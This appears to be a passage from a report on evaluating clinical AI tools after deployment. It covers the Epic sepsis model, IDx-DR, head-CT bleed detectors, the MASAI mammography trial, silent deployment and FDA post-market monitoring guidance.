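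Much of the difference came from how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the ones federal agencies use, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

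According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but cannot explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but the model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each such patient.

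Later research supported the concern about timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. A model can look accurate by relying on the tests doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, but such a model gives little early warning.

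Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and organ failure. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on local records. To compare the systems, they chose a score threshold for each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

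| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The AUCs are close to or above Epic's own measurements of 0.83 to 0.86, and better than the old version's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. However, the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting those patients as missed would lower the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%. Sepsis-3 also counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, which would help make the alert look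 correct, although sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested the new version against three definitions of sepsis in the same 198,494 encounters. Its AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. When they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Using the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff instead did not lower it.

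As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the original model, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new one, according to figures from Epic that Wong, Currey and colleagues cite.

### Authorized devices in ordinary practice

IDx-DR, the software for diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorized in 2018, had stronger premarket evidence than most devices. Its maker tested it prospectively on 900 patients in primary care offices. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports 87.2% sensitivity, 90.7% specificity, and usable images from 96.1% of patients. The company had set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*.

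*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on the software's use in 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Germany. Only 555 (63.4%) got a result. Staff could not take a full set of images of 92 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 228. Among patients with a result, the software gave the same disease grade as an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2%, a higher grade in 41.0% and a lower grade in 4.8%. For severe disease, it had a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%.

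The comparison with the premarket trial is not exact. The German version sorts patients into four grades, while the FDA authorized a yes-or-no result for disease that is more than mild. The German patients included children and were in the hospital for treatment. The protocol also prohibited eye drops to widen the pupils and retakes of images that the software had rejected. In patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm, the software gave a result for only 32%. Results also depended on who took the images. One nurse failed to get images of 15.8% of patients, and another failed with 3.3%. The software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's images on the first day and none on the fourth.

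Studies of AI for diabetic eye disease often leave out patients without usable images. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies in which the software performed well on gradable images, with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. But at one hospital in Germany, staff could not get a full set of images for 37% of patients with severe disease in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients, so those who most needed a diagnosis were more likely to go without one. A clinic can avoid missing their disease by referring everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist, but it will then have to make more referrals.

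The choice of product can matter even more. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, gave the vendors of three FDA-cleared programs the same 3,902 head CT scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The scans were consecutive, apart from a few exclusions such as tumors and repeat scans, and 176 showed bleeding. Two of the vendors asked to remain anonymous.

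| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Program B | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Aidoc | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| First radiologist, usually a resident | 86.4% | 99.4% | 87.9% |
| Second radiologist | 95.5% | 99.5% | 90.8% |

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3%. Aidoc came close to that sensitivity and exceeded that specificity on ordinary scans, while the other two programs missed more than a third of bleeds. All three ran at the vendors' default thresholds. A lower threshold might have raised the sensitivity of the weaker two, but with more false alarms.

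The Stockholm figures could overstate the accuracy of every reader in the table, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called negative. Järlevi and colleagues also calculated that Aidoc would raise the first radiologist's sensitivity to 96.0% without lowering specificity. That calculation assumes the radiologist accepts every correct alarm and dismisses every false one. The hospital was not using any of the programs at the time, so the study could not test how radiologists would respond to alarms.

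Results for a single product also vary between hospitals. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* cites studies of one program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on chest scans done for other reasons. Its sensitivity was 82.5%, 90.7% and 95.5% in three groups of patients. Some of this spread may be due to chance, since the first group had only about 40 patients with clots.

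### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested AI as part of a working screening program in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with Transpara, a program that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as FDA-approved. The software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists support in detecting cancer.

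The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The confidence interval rules out a larger increase, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

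In a trial described in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Sensitivity rose because screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 of 6.76 without. Most of the improvement came from the 1.4 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper considers the benefit probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

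MASAI provides evidence that archived scans cannot, because it measured what happened when radiologists used the software on ordinary patients in an organized program. Its results apply most directly to Transpara version 1.7 in Swedish screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The newer version's AUC of 0.928 was in line with earlier results for other AI programs on Norwegian screening data. It seems at least as accurate as version 1.7, but it would send different mammograms to a second radiologist, and MASAI did not test how that would affect patients.

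### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose a manufacturer claims a sensitivity of 90%, and a hospital measures 80% two years after installing the device. The original estimate may have been too high, the hospital may always have differed from the test sites, or performance may have fallen since installation. Only the last is drift. The hospital's single measurement is consistent with all three, so distinguishing them requires data from other places and times.

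| Explanation | Ordinary patients at the original test sites | This hospital, first months | This hospital, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate was too high | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The site differed from the start | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Performance fell later | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The measurements are comparable only if they all use the same software version, threshold and reference standard. At Mass General Brigham, changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by as much as 0.09 with the same model and patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* cites a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another. A hospital that uses a stricter definition than the manufacturer did can therefore find a gap even if the device performs exactly as it did in the premarket study.

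The evidence suggests that the gap for the first Epic model arose mainly because the original estimate was too high. The low AUC at Michigan came from 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain it. Epic's definition of sepsis and its timing also made the task easier. However, the Michigan researchers did not repeat their test at Epic's original sites, so differences between hospitals may also have contributed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of that version.

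The revised model's AUCs varied between sites, falling on both sides of Epic's estimate. They were lower at the two sites made up only of specialized referral hospitals, where patients were more complex and more often developed sepsis later in their stay. A hospital that suspects its mix of patients explains a gap can compare accuracy within each group. With the stroke software, it could compare sensitivity with the earlier figures for blockages in the first segment, then do the same for those in the smaller branches. If both matched, the mix of blockages would account for the lower overall figure.

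Detecting drift requires repeated measurements at one site. Alerts surged in 2020, but without accuracy figures the surge does not show that the model got worse. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for less than six months and detected no drift. Kopanitsa's study of four systems is more informative because it separates the first six months from later use. Any of the three explanations could account for the early fall in the imaging system's AUC. The later fall is a change over time at one site, although treatment prompted by the output may have contributed.

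A hospital that has no measurements from a model's first months of use can sometimes reconstruct them by running the same version of the model on stored scans from that period. This works less well for a model like Epic's, because the records may contain results that arrived after the model would have made its prediction, and because doctors may have acted on its alerts.

The right response to a gap depends on its cause. If the premarket estimate was too high, the manufacturer needs to correct its claim for every customer. If the site differs from those in the premarket studies, the hospital may need its own threshold, local training, or a different product. If performance has fallen, the hospital and manufacturer need to find out what changed and when.

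## Phased deployment, from silent testing to routine use

A hospital can find some of these gaps before they affect anyone's care by testing a device on its own patients. In phased deployment, the hospital increases exposure (how many patients and sites the device covers) and reliance (how much care depends on its output) step by step, with criteria set in advance for each step. For example, a hospital might test the program that finds bleeding on head CT scans on stored scans, then run it on new scans with the output hidden. It could then let the program reorder the queue for one shift of radiologists, and later for the whole department.

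### Trials, software rollouts and change plans

A clinical trial estimates how a device affects patients, usually by comparing care with and without it, and researchers hope the result will apply at other hospitals. Phased deployment helps one hospital decide what to do next. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, makes a similar distinction between producing scientific evidence and governing a system in use. A hospital group can combine a trial with phased deployment, for example by switching on the CT program in six emergency departments in random order, one a month, and comparing the departments that have it with those still waiting.

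Software companies also release products in stages. They might send an update to 5% of users, watch for crashes and slow responses, and then send it to everyone. These checks test technical stability but not accuracy, so a program that misread every scan would pass if it responded quickly and didn't crash.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), covers changes to the device itself. In phased deployment, the hospital changes how it uses the device, even though the device may stay the same. If a manufacturer releases a retrained version under its PCCP, each hospital still has to decide whether to run that version silently before relying on it.

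No FDA regulation or guidance imposes a general requirement to deploy AI in phases. The performance monitoring section of the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance doesn't recommend phases either. Hospitals that deploy AI in phases do so by choice or on professional advice.

### Setting the criteria

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that a hospital make an explicit decision after the pilot to expand, revise or stop, based on evidence of safety, benefit and workflow fit that it specified beforehand. A hospital that waits for the results before choosing its criteria will find it hard to stop, because by then it has paid for the software and trained its staff. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, advises against universal cutoffs and recommends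 that clinical and development teams set thresholds together, according to the clinical risk of the particular use.

The criteria below are invented for the CT program, which has a claimed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%.

| Phase | Go on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Test on stored local scans | The program flags at least 85% of known bleeds and at most 8% of other scans | It fails on images from one of the hospital's scanners |
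| Silent deployment | It flags at least 120 of 139 confirmed bleeds and returns 98% of results within five minutes | Results stop arriving, or it flags nearly every scan |
| Limited supervised use | Radiologists open scans with bleeding sooner than before | A bleed that the program missed waits longer than the hospital's limit |
| Wider use | Each new site also reads these scans sooner | Radiologists at a site start to ignore the alarms |
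| Routine use with monitoring | There is no further phase | Sensitivity in regular checks falls below 80% |

A hospital can stop using the software in care without removing it by returning it to silent mode, where it continues to produce results that staff can study. This is safe only if the department can still manage without the software, which is harder if staff are out of practice or the hospital has cut their numbers.

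### Testing on stored local data

The first phase tests whether the model works on the hospital's own patients and equipment. Staff run the locked model on past cases with known answers, which can take days instead of months and puts no patient at risk. They can also select enough cases of a rare condition, or enough images from an unusual scanner, to check performance on each.

Stored data have usually been cleaned up. The scans are complete, the final reports are in the record, and nobody is waiting for an answer. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes software for diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in a large retrospective study and then failed in clinics in Thailand. The software rejected images because of poor lighting and timed out on slow internet connections, problems that disrupted the nurses' work and that a test on stored photographs would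 not have revealed.

### Silent deployment

In silent deployment, also called shadow deployment, the program processes new patients' data as they arrive, but the clinicians treating those patients can't see its output. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this adds to a retrospective test by showing the hospital whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether more data are missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the program impractical.

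Hiding the output also makes accuracy easier to measure, because a warning that doctors never see cannot change the outcome it predicts.

The best-known example of silent testing comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. In some infants the swelling goes away, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed, so that some children might avoid invasive tests. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model and recorded its predictions.

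| Test of the version that used images only | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with the image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger on average, and a different share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the team first added age and side to the model. This raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the model's performance.

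The team had already used the first silent trial to find and fix the fault, so good results on the same images would have been weak evidence that the repair worked on new patients. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidney scans from 202 patients. This trial confirmed that the repair worked, but the model still flagged about half of the kidneys that were not obstructed.

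The second trial was too small to show much about some groups of patients. The final version, which also used age and side, had 100% sensitivity in girls, but only six of the girls' scans showed an obstructed kidney. The reference standard was also imperfect, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, a decision that can depend on the surgeon and the family.

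The researchers also used this phase to find out whether the tool was practical and acceptable. It took less than a minute to produce a prediction. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others worried that AI would replace contact with their doctor.

Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) have used silent deployment too. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a chest X-ray system that ran silently first, in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. They reviewed its output afterwards using anonymized data. Anonymizing the data protects privacy, but it may make it hard to call back a patient if the system found something the radiologist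 missed. A hospital should therefore decide before a silent phase who will look at disagreements, how soon, and whether they can identify the patient.

A silent phase cannot show how clinicians will respond to the program. They may ignore correct alarms, trust wrong ones, or spend so long checking the output that the program saves no time. *High Time for Pathology AI* argues that silent use of software for reading tissue samples can suggest that the software would help the workflow, but cannot establish that it reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

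Published silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that met its criteria. Most reported the AUC and similar measures. Far fewer reported checking the output against the patients' actual clinical status in that setting, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The review found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched more broadly for studies of AI after development and included only 18. They found little direct evidence from live use, most of it from radiology and high-income countries.

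Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write guidance for silent trials, wants them to become mandatory for hospitals adopting AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. The Toronto case is a good argument for this, because the silent trial showed that the model would have been useless in the clinic, without harming anyone. But until there is an agreed standard, a hospital could satisfy such a rule by running the software for a few weeks without checking its answers.

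### How long a silent phase takes

The length of a silent phase depends mostly on how quickly the hospital sees confirmed cases of the disease. Suppose it wants to estimate the CT program's sensitivity, which it expects to be near 90%, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of patients with bleeding is

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3,

which rounds up to 139. If the hospital performs 500 head scans a week and 4% show bleeding, it sees 20 bleeds a week and needs seven weeks.

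Estimating specificity takes much less time. Over the same seven weeks, the hospital would collect about 3,360 scans without bleeding, enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within 0.7 percentage points.

A more precise estimate, or an estimate for a single scanner, would take longer. The hospital would need 385 bleeds and about 20 weeks to estimate sensitivity to within 3 percentage points. It would need 35 weeks to reach the original precision for one scanner that handles a fifth of its patients.

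The exit criterion must allow for chance. If the hospital required the program to find at least 90% of the bleeds, a program with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would fail about half the time. Under the criterion in the table, which requires finding at least 120 of the 139 bleeds, that program would pass about 94% of the time, and a program with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass less than 5% of the time.

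The hospital also has to establish which scans show bleeding. If staff check only the scans that the program flags, they won't find the bleeds it misses and can't calculate its sensitivity. A second expert reading of all 3,500 scans would be expensive. Instead, the hospital can start from the radiologists' ordinary reports and have an expert review each scan on which the report and the program disagree. If the reports are correct and the program performs as claimed, the expert will review about 182 such scans, of which 168 are false alarms and 14 are missed bleeds. The expert should also review a random sample of the scans on which they agree, because the radiologist and the program may have missed the same bleed.

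### Limited and wider use

In limited supervised use, a small group of clinicians sees the program's output for the first time. Each clinician remains responsible for the decision, and someone reviews problems as they arise. The hospital wants to know whether clinicians respond to the output in a way that improves care, and whether the program creates new risks.

Some risks exist only in live use. At 500 scans a week, the CT program would flag 18 of the 20 scans with bleeding and 24 scans without bleeding. Those 42 scans would move ahead of the others in the queue, so the two patients whose bleeding the program missed may wait longer than they would have without the program. A silent phase can identify the missed bleeds, but it doesn't reorder the queue, so the delay occurs only once the program is live.

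How cautious this phase should be depends on what the output influences. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* discusses AI that labels structures on the video during gallbladder removal, where cutting the bile duct by mistake can cause lasting injury. It recommends requiring stronger evidence as the output comes closer to an irreversible surgical action. It proposes following silent deployment with small live studies of how surgeons use the system and how it fails, and only then comparing it with ordinary surgery.

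Limited use usually involves too few patients to show a change in rare outcomes such as bile duct injury. The first users may also be volunteers who like the software and know its weaknesses. Wider use tests whether the results hold at other sites, on night shifts, and among staff who did not ask for the software. Hospitals can compare sites that have started using it with those that have not. Even a large rollout provides little evidence of performance years later if it lasts only a few months.

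A program in routine use needs continued monitoring to check whether it still performs as it did when the hospital began relying on it. Monitoring can show that accuracy has fallen without showing why. It also can't establish that patients still benefit if there is no comparison group receiving care without the program.

### The four-phase framework from Mass General Brigham and Stanford

The comparison with drug trials is several years old. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed research phases for AI by analogy with those for drugs and devices. In 2025, Jacqueline You and colleagues at Mass General Brigham and Stanford adapted the four phases of clinical research to the deployment of AI in health systems. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe their framework:

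- In phase 1 (safety), the hospital runs the model on past records or in silent mode.
- In phase 2 (efficacy), the model processes live data under controlled conditions, with little or none of its output visible to clinicians. The hospital sets thresholds for monitoring and decides who will act on the output.
- In phase 3 (effectiveness), several clinical settings use the tool, and the hospital compares it with existing care.
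- In phase 4 (monitoring), the hospital watches for drift and harm, and updates or withdraws the tool.

Silent testing can fall into either of the first two phases, so the labels alone are not enough to tell how far a hospital has gone. The framework also covers software that is not a medical device, such as a tool that drafts clinical notes from conversations between patients and clinicians. In an example of phase 3, Stanford and Mass General Brigham piloted the tool in several specialties, compared its notes with those that clinicians wrote, and assessed its effect on burnout.

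The analogy with drugs has limits. A drug's chemical composition stays the same across phases, but a company may update its software halfway through a hospital's pilot. A drug also completes the first three phases before approval, whereas a hospital may begin phase 1 with a device that the FDA authorized years ago. The framework is a reasonable way to organize the work, but it is a proposal with examples and does not test whether patients do better when hospitals deploy AI this way.

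### The five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, discusses a similar series of steps for gathering evidence before authorization of devices that generate text or other content. A manufacturer would first run the finished device through standardized tests, then check its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions, a step the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The FDA states that the paper is not guidance and does not set expectations for the evidence in future applications.

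*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorization, lists five forms of clinical confirmation in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure. They are easiest to compare when applied to a single device, such as a hypothetical chatbot that asks patients about chest pain and advises them whether to go to an emergency department.

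Retrospective evaluation would run the chatbot on real messages from past patients, with synthetic cases added where real ones are scarce. The chatbot could not ask those patients follow-up questions, so the evaluation would test its advice better than its questioning.

In silent deployment, the chatbot would process new messages while nurses continued to answer them, and the manufacturer would record its advice without showing it to anyone involved. One weakness of this method is that the chatbot would receive answers to the nurses' questions, and might have obtained different information by asking its own.

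Standardized patient interactions fill this gap. Trained actors play patients with set histories, as they do in medical school examinations, and talk to the chatbot. The manufacturer can include dangerous cases without putting anyone at risk. However, an actor who has learned a script may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would.

In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the chatbot's output on real cases, with or without blinding. This is useful when several answers are acceptable, although experts may disagree. The FDA is considering whether independent third parties could supply these experts, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

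In a prospective study, patients or clinicians use the chatbot under a research protocol, sometimes with random assignment. Of the five forms, only this one can measure whether real patients follow the advice and do better. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA does not suggest every generative AI device would need such a study.

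The FDA has not decided what level of performance is good enough. It could compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice, which could be an easier standard to meet. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review or no care at all. For some uses, it might evaluate the clinician and the AI together. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the five forms reasonable and notes that other types of device have used them before. She expects the difficult part to be choosing sample sizes and statistical methods, on which the FDA asked for advice.

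Hospitals and manufacturers use some of the same methods to make different decisions. A manufacturer uses clinical confirmation to support an application to the FDA, and a hospital runs its own phases afterwards to decide whether to rely on the device. A silent test at three hospitals before authorization cannot show whether a fourth hospital sends the program images in the right format. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

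### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), launched the AI Airlock in 2024. It is a regulatory sandbox in which companies, regulators and the health service use real products to work on questions that existing rules do not settle. One pilot project, from the company Newton's Tree, concerned monitoring AI performance across hospitals.

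The Airlock can help regulators work out what evidence to ask for. Not every product has to go through it, and taking part does not authorize a product for sale. A hospital buying a product that has been through the program still has to test it locally.

### Unsupervised reporting of normal chest X-rays

Reliance on AI increases most when no clinician checks its output. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal for the UK in which AI would report normal chest X-rays by itself and send the rest to radiologists. Clinicians could still ask a radiologist to review any image. The proposal is attractive because the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

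UK law currently prohibits software from reporting X-rays on its own, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign each report. Oxipit already has a European CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality, but the mark does not override the UK rule. Under data protection law, patients could also opt out of a diagnosis made entirely by a machine.

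Software that catches nearly all abnormal X-rays can also flag many normal ones. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was above 99%, but specificity was only 28% to 67%. If a hospital took 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, software with 99% sensitivity and those specificities would wrongly report 5 abnormal X-rays as normal and correctly clear between 140 and 335 normal ones. Radiologists would have 15% to 34% fewer X-rays to read, and between 1 in 29 and 1 in 68 of the automatic reports would be wrong. Some of the errors would be harmless, and radiologists make errors too, so Nash and colleagues propose requiring the software to do at least as well as the professional standard for human reporting.

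They also want the profession or regulators to define a normal X-ray. Old scarring may be unimportant in an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease but worth investigating in a 20-year-old. Even when everyone agrees that an X-ray is normal, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan. An automatic report could fail to mention this if the software does not use the patient's history.

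A hospital could approach unsupervised use through the usual phases, but in the last one it would lose information it needs to find the software's mistakes, because radiologists would no longer read the images the software calls normal. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists continue to report a random sample of these X-rays. The sample would have to be fairly large. If 1.5% of the automatic reports were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 22% of the time.

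Low public support is another obstacle. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported its autonomous use. Responsibility for a missed cancer is also unclear. Manufacturers' instructions typically make the health professional responsible for decisions, which is hard to apply when no professional has seen the image.

### Cost, delay and small hospitals

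Phases cost money before the hospital gets any benefit. Staff have to connect the software, collect the right answers and analyze the results. A silent phase may also need ethics review. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, US review boards can usually expedite this review, but they must also determine whether the system is a medical device. These costs are still small compared with those of a randomized trial. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because they can help developers choose a good model before paying for a randomized trial.

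Silent testing can harm patients by delaying the use of a program that works. During seven weeks of it, about 140 patients with bleeding would pass through the example hospital without the program's help. But the hospital doesn't yet know whether the program works there, and seven weeks is short compared with the years it may use the program. The case for a long silent phase is much stronger when the program's answer would be final than when the program only reorders a queue that radiologists will read in full anyway, or when patients would otherwise wait weeks for any reading.

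Silent trials are harder for small hospitals to run. Kwong and colleagues list what a trial needs, including enough patients, AI expertise, data storage, and a clinician who can secure funding. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* advises health systems to check that they have the staff for local validation and monitoring before they adopt AI. Anbil and Khot expect most of the testing to take place at large academic centers. Even with the right staff, a hospital that performs 50 head scans a week would need about 70 weeks to collect 139 cases of bleeding.

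A small hospital can still detect the worst failures quickly. In Toronto, the model flagged every kidney, although its earlier specificity was 69%. If that specificity had held, the chance of it flagging ten unobstructed kidneys in a row would have been less than 1 in 100,000, assuming the results were independent. A small hospital could find a fault like this within days, without waiting for a confirmed case of disease.

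Small hospitals can pool their results to estimate sensitivity precisely, if they use the same version of the program and the same definition of bleeding. Ten hospitals with 50 scans a week each would together reach 139 bleeds in seven weeks, or about 14 per hospital. They should also look at each hospital's results separately, because a program that found 90% of bleeds at nine hospitals and none at the tenth would still have a pooled sensitivity of 81%. Fourteen cases are enough to notice a complete failure at one hospital, but too few to reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 75%.

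## What regulators ask manufacturers to monitor after sale

A single hospital may see too few cases to notice that a device has become less accurate. The manufacturer can compare results from all its customers, and regulators can compel it to act. In the United States, the FDA has described the monitoring it would like manufacturers to do, but requires only some of it. European and British law require a monitoring system for every medical device, but do not specify how much accuracy an AI model may lose before its manufacturer has to respond.

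### Why the FDA recommends monitoring

The FDA's recommendations take up about two pages in Section XI of its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The agency reasons that a model depends heavily on its training data, so its performance can be particularly sensitive to changes in its inputs. Patient populations, disease patterns and data sources change after sale, and the manufacturer cannot fully control them, so testing before authorization may not be enough to control the risks.

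The FDA also warns that users may not notice a change in performance. If software runs with little human involvement, nobody may be checking its answers. If it predicts a future event, the clinician who sees the prediction may not see the outcome. For example, an emergency doctor might rely on a low sepsis score, go home before the patient develops sepsis on a ward, and never learn that the score was wrong.

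The FDA acknowledges that a change in inputs does not always endanger patients, but it wants manufacturers to work out how each change affects the device's safety and effectiveness.

### What a plan should contain

The FDA recommends that manufacturers write a performance monitoring plan as part of their quality system, the set of procedures by which a company controls the design and production of its devices. The plan should describe how the manufacturer will collect and analyze data to find changes in the model's performance and assess what they mean for patients. It should also cover possible causes of a decline:

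- changes in patient demographics or in how common the disease is
- shifts in the input data
- faults in the data pipeline, such as missing values, duplicate records or data of the wrong type
- changes in how users behave or in who the users are

This list fits the evidence on drift fairly well. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs were more strongly associated with poor calibration than demographic changes were, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggested that AI may change the doctors who use it. However, the FDA does not discuss alerts that lead to treatment and so prevent the event they predict. A manufacturer could follow Section XI closely and still count these alerts as errors, concluding that a successful warning system is failing.

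The plan should also describe how the manufacturer will respond, through software updates, other measures to reduce the risk, and corrective action. Some of these responses need a new submission to the FDA, unless a PCCP already covers them. The manufacturer should explain how it will tell users about the monitoring results and its response to them.

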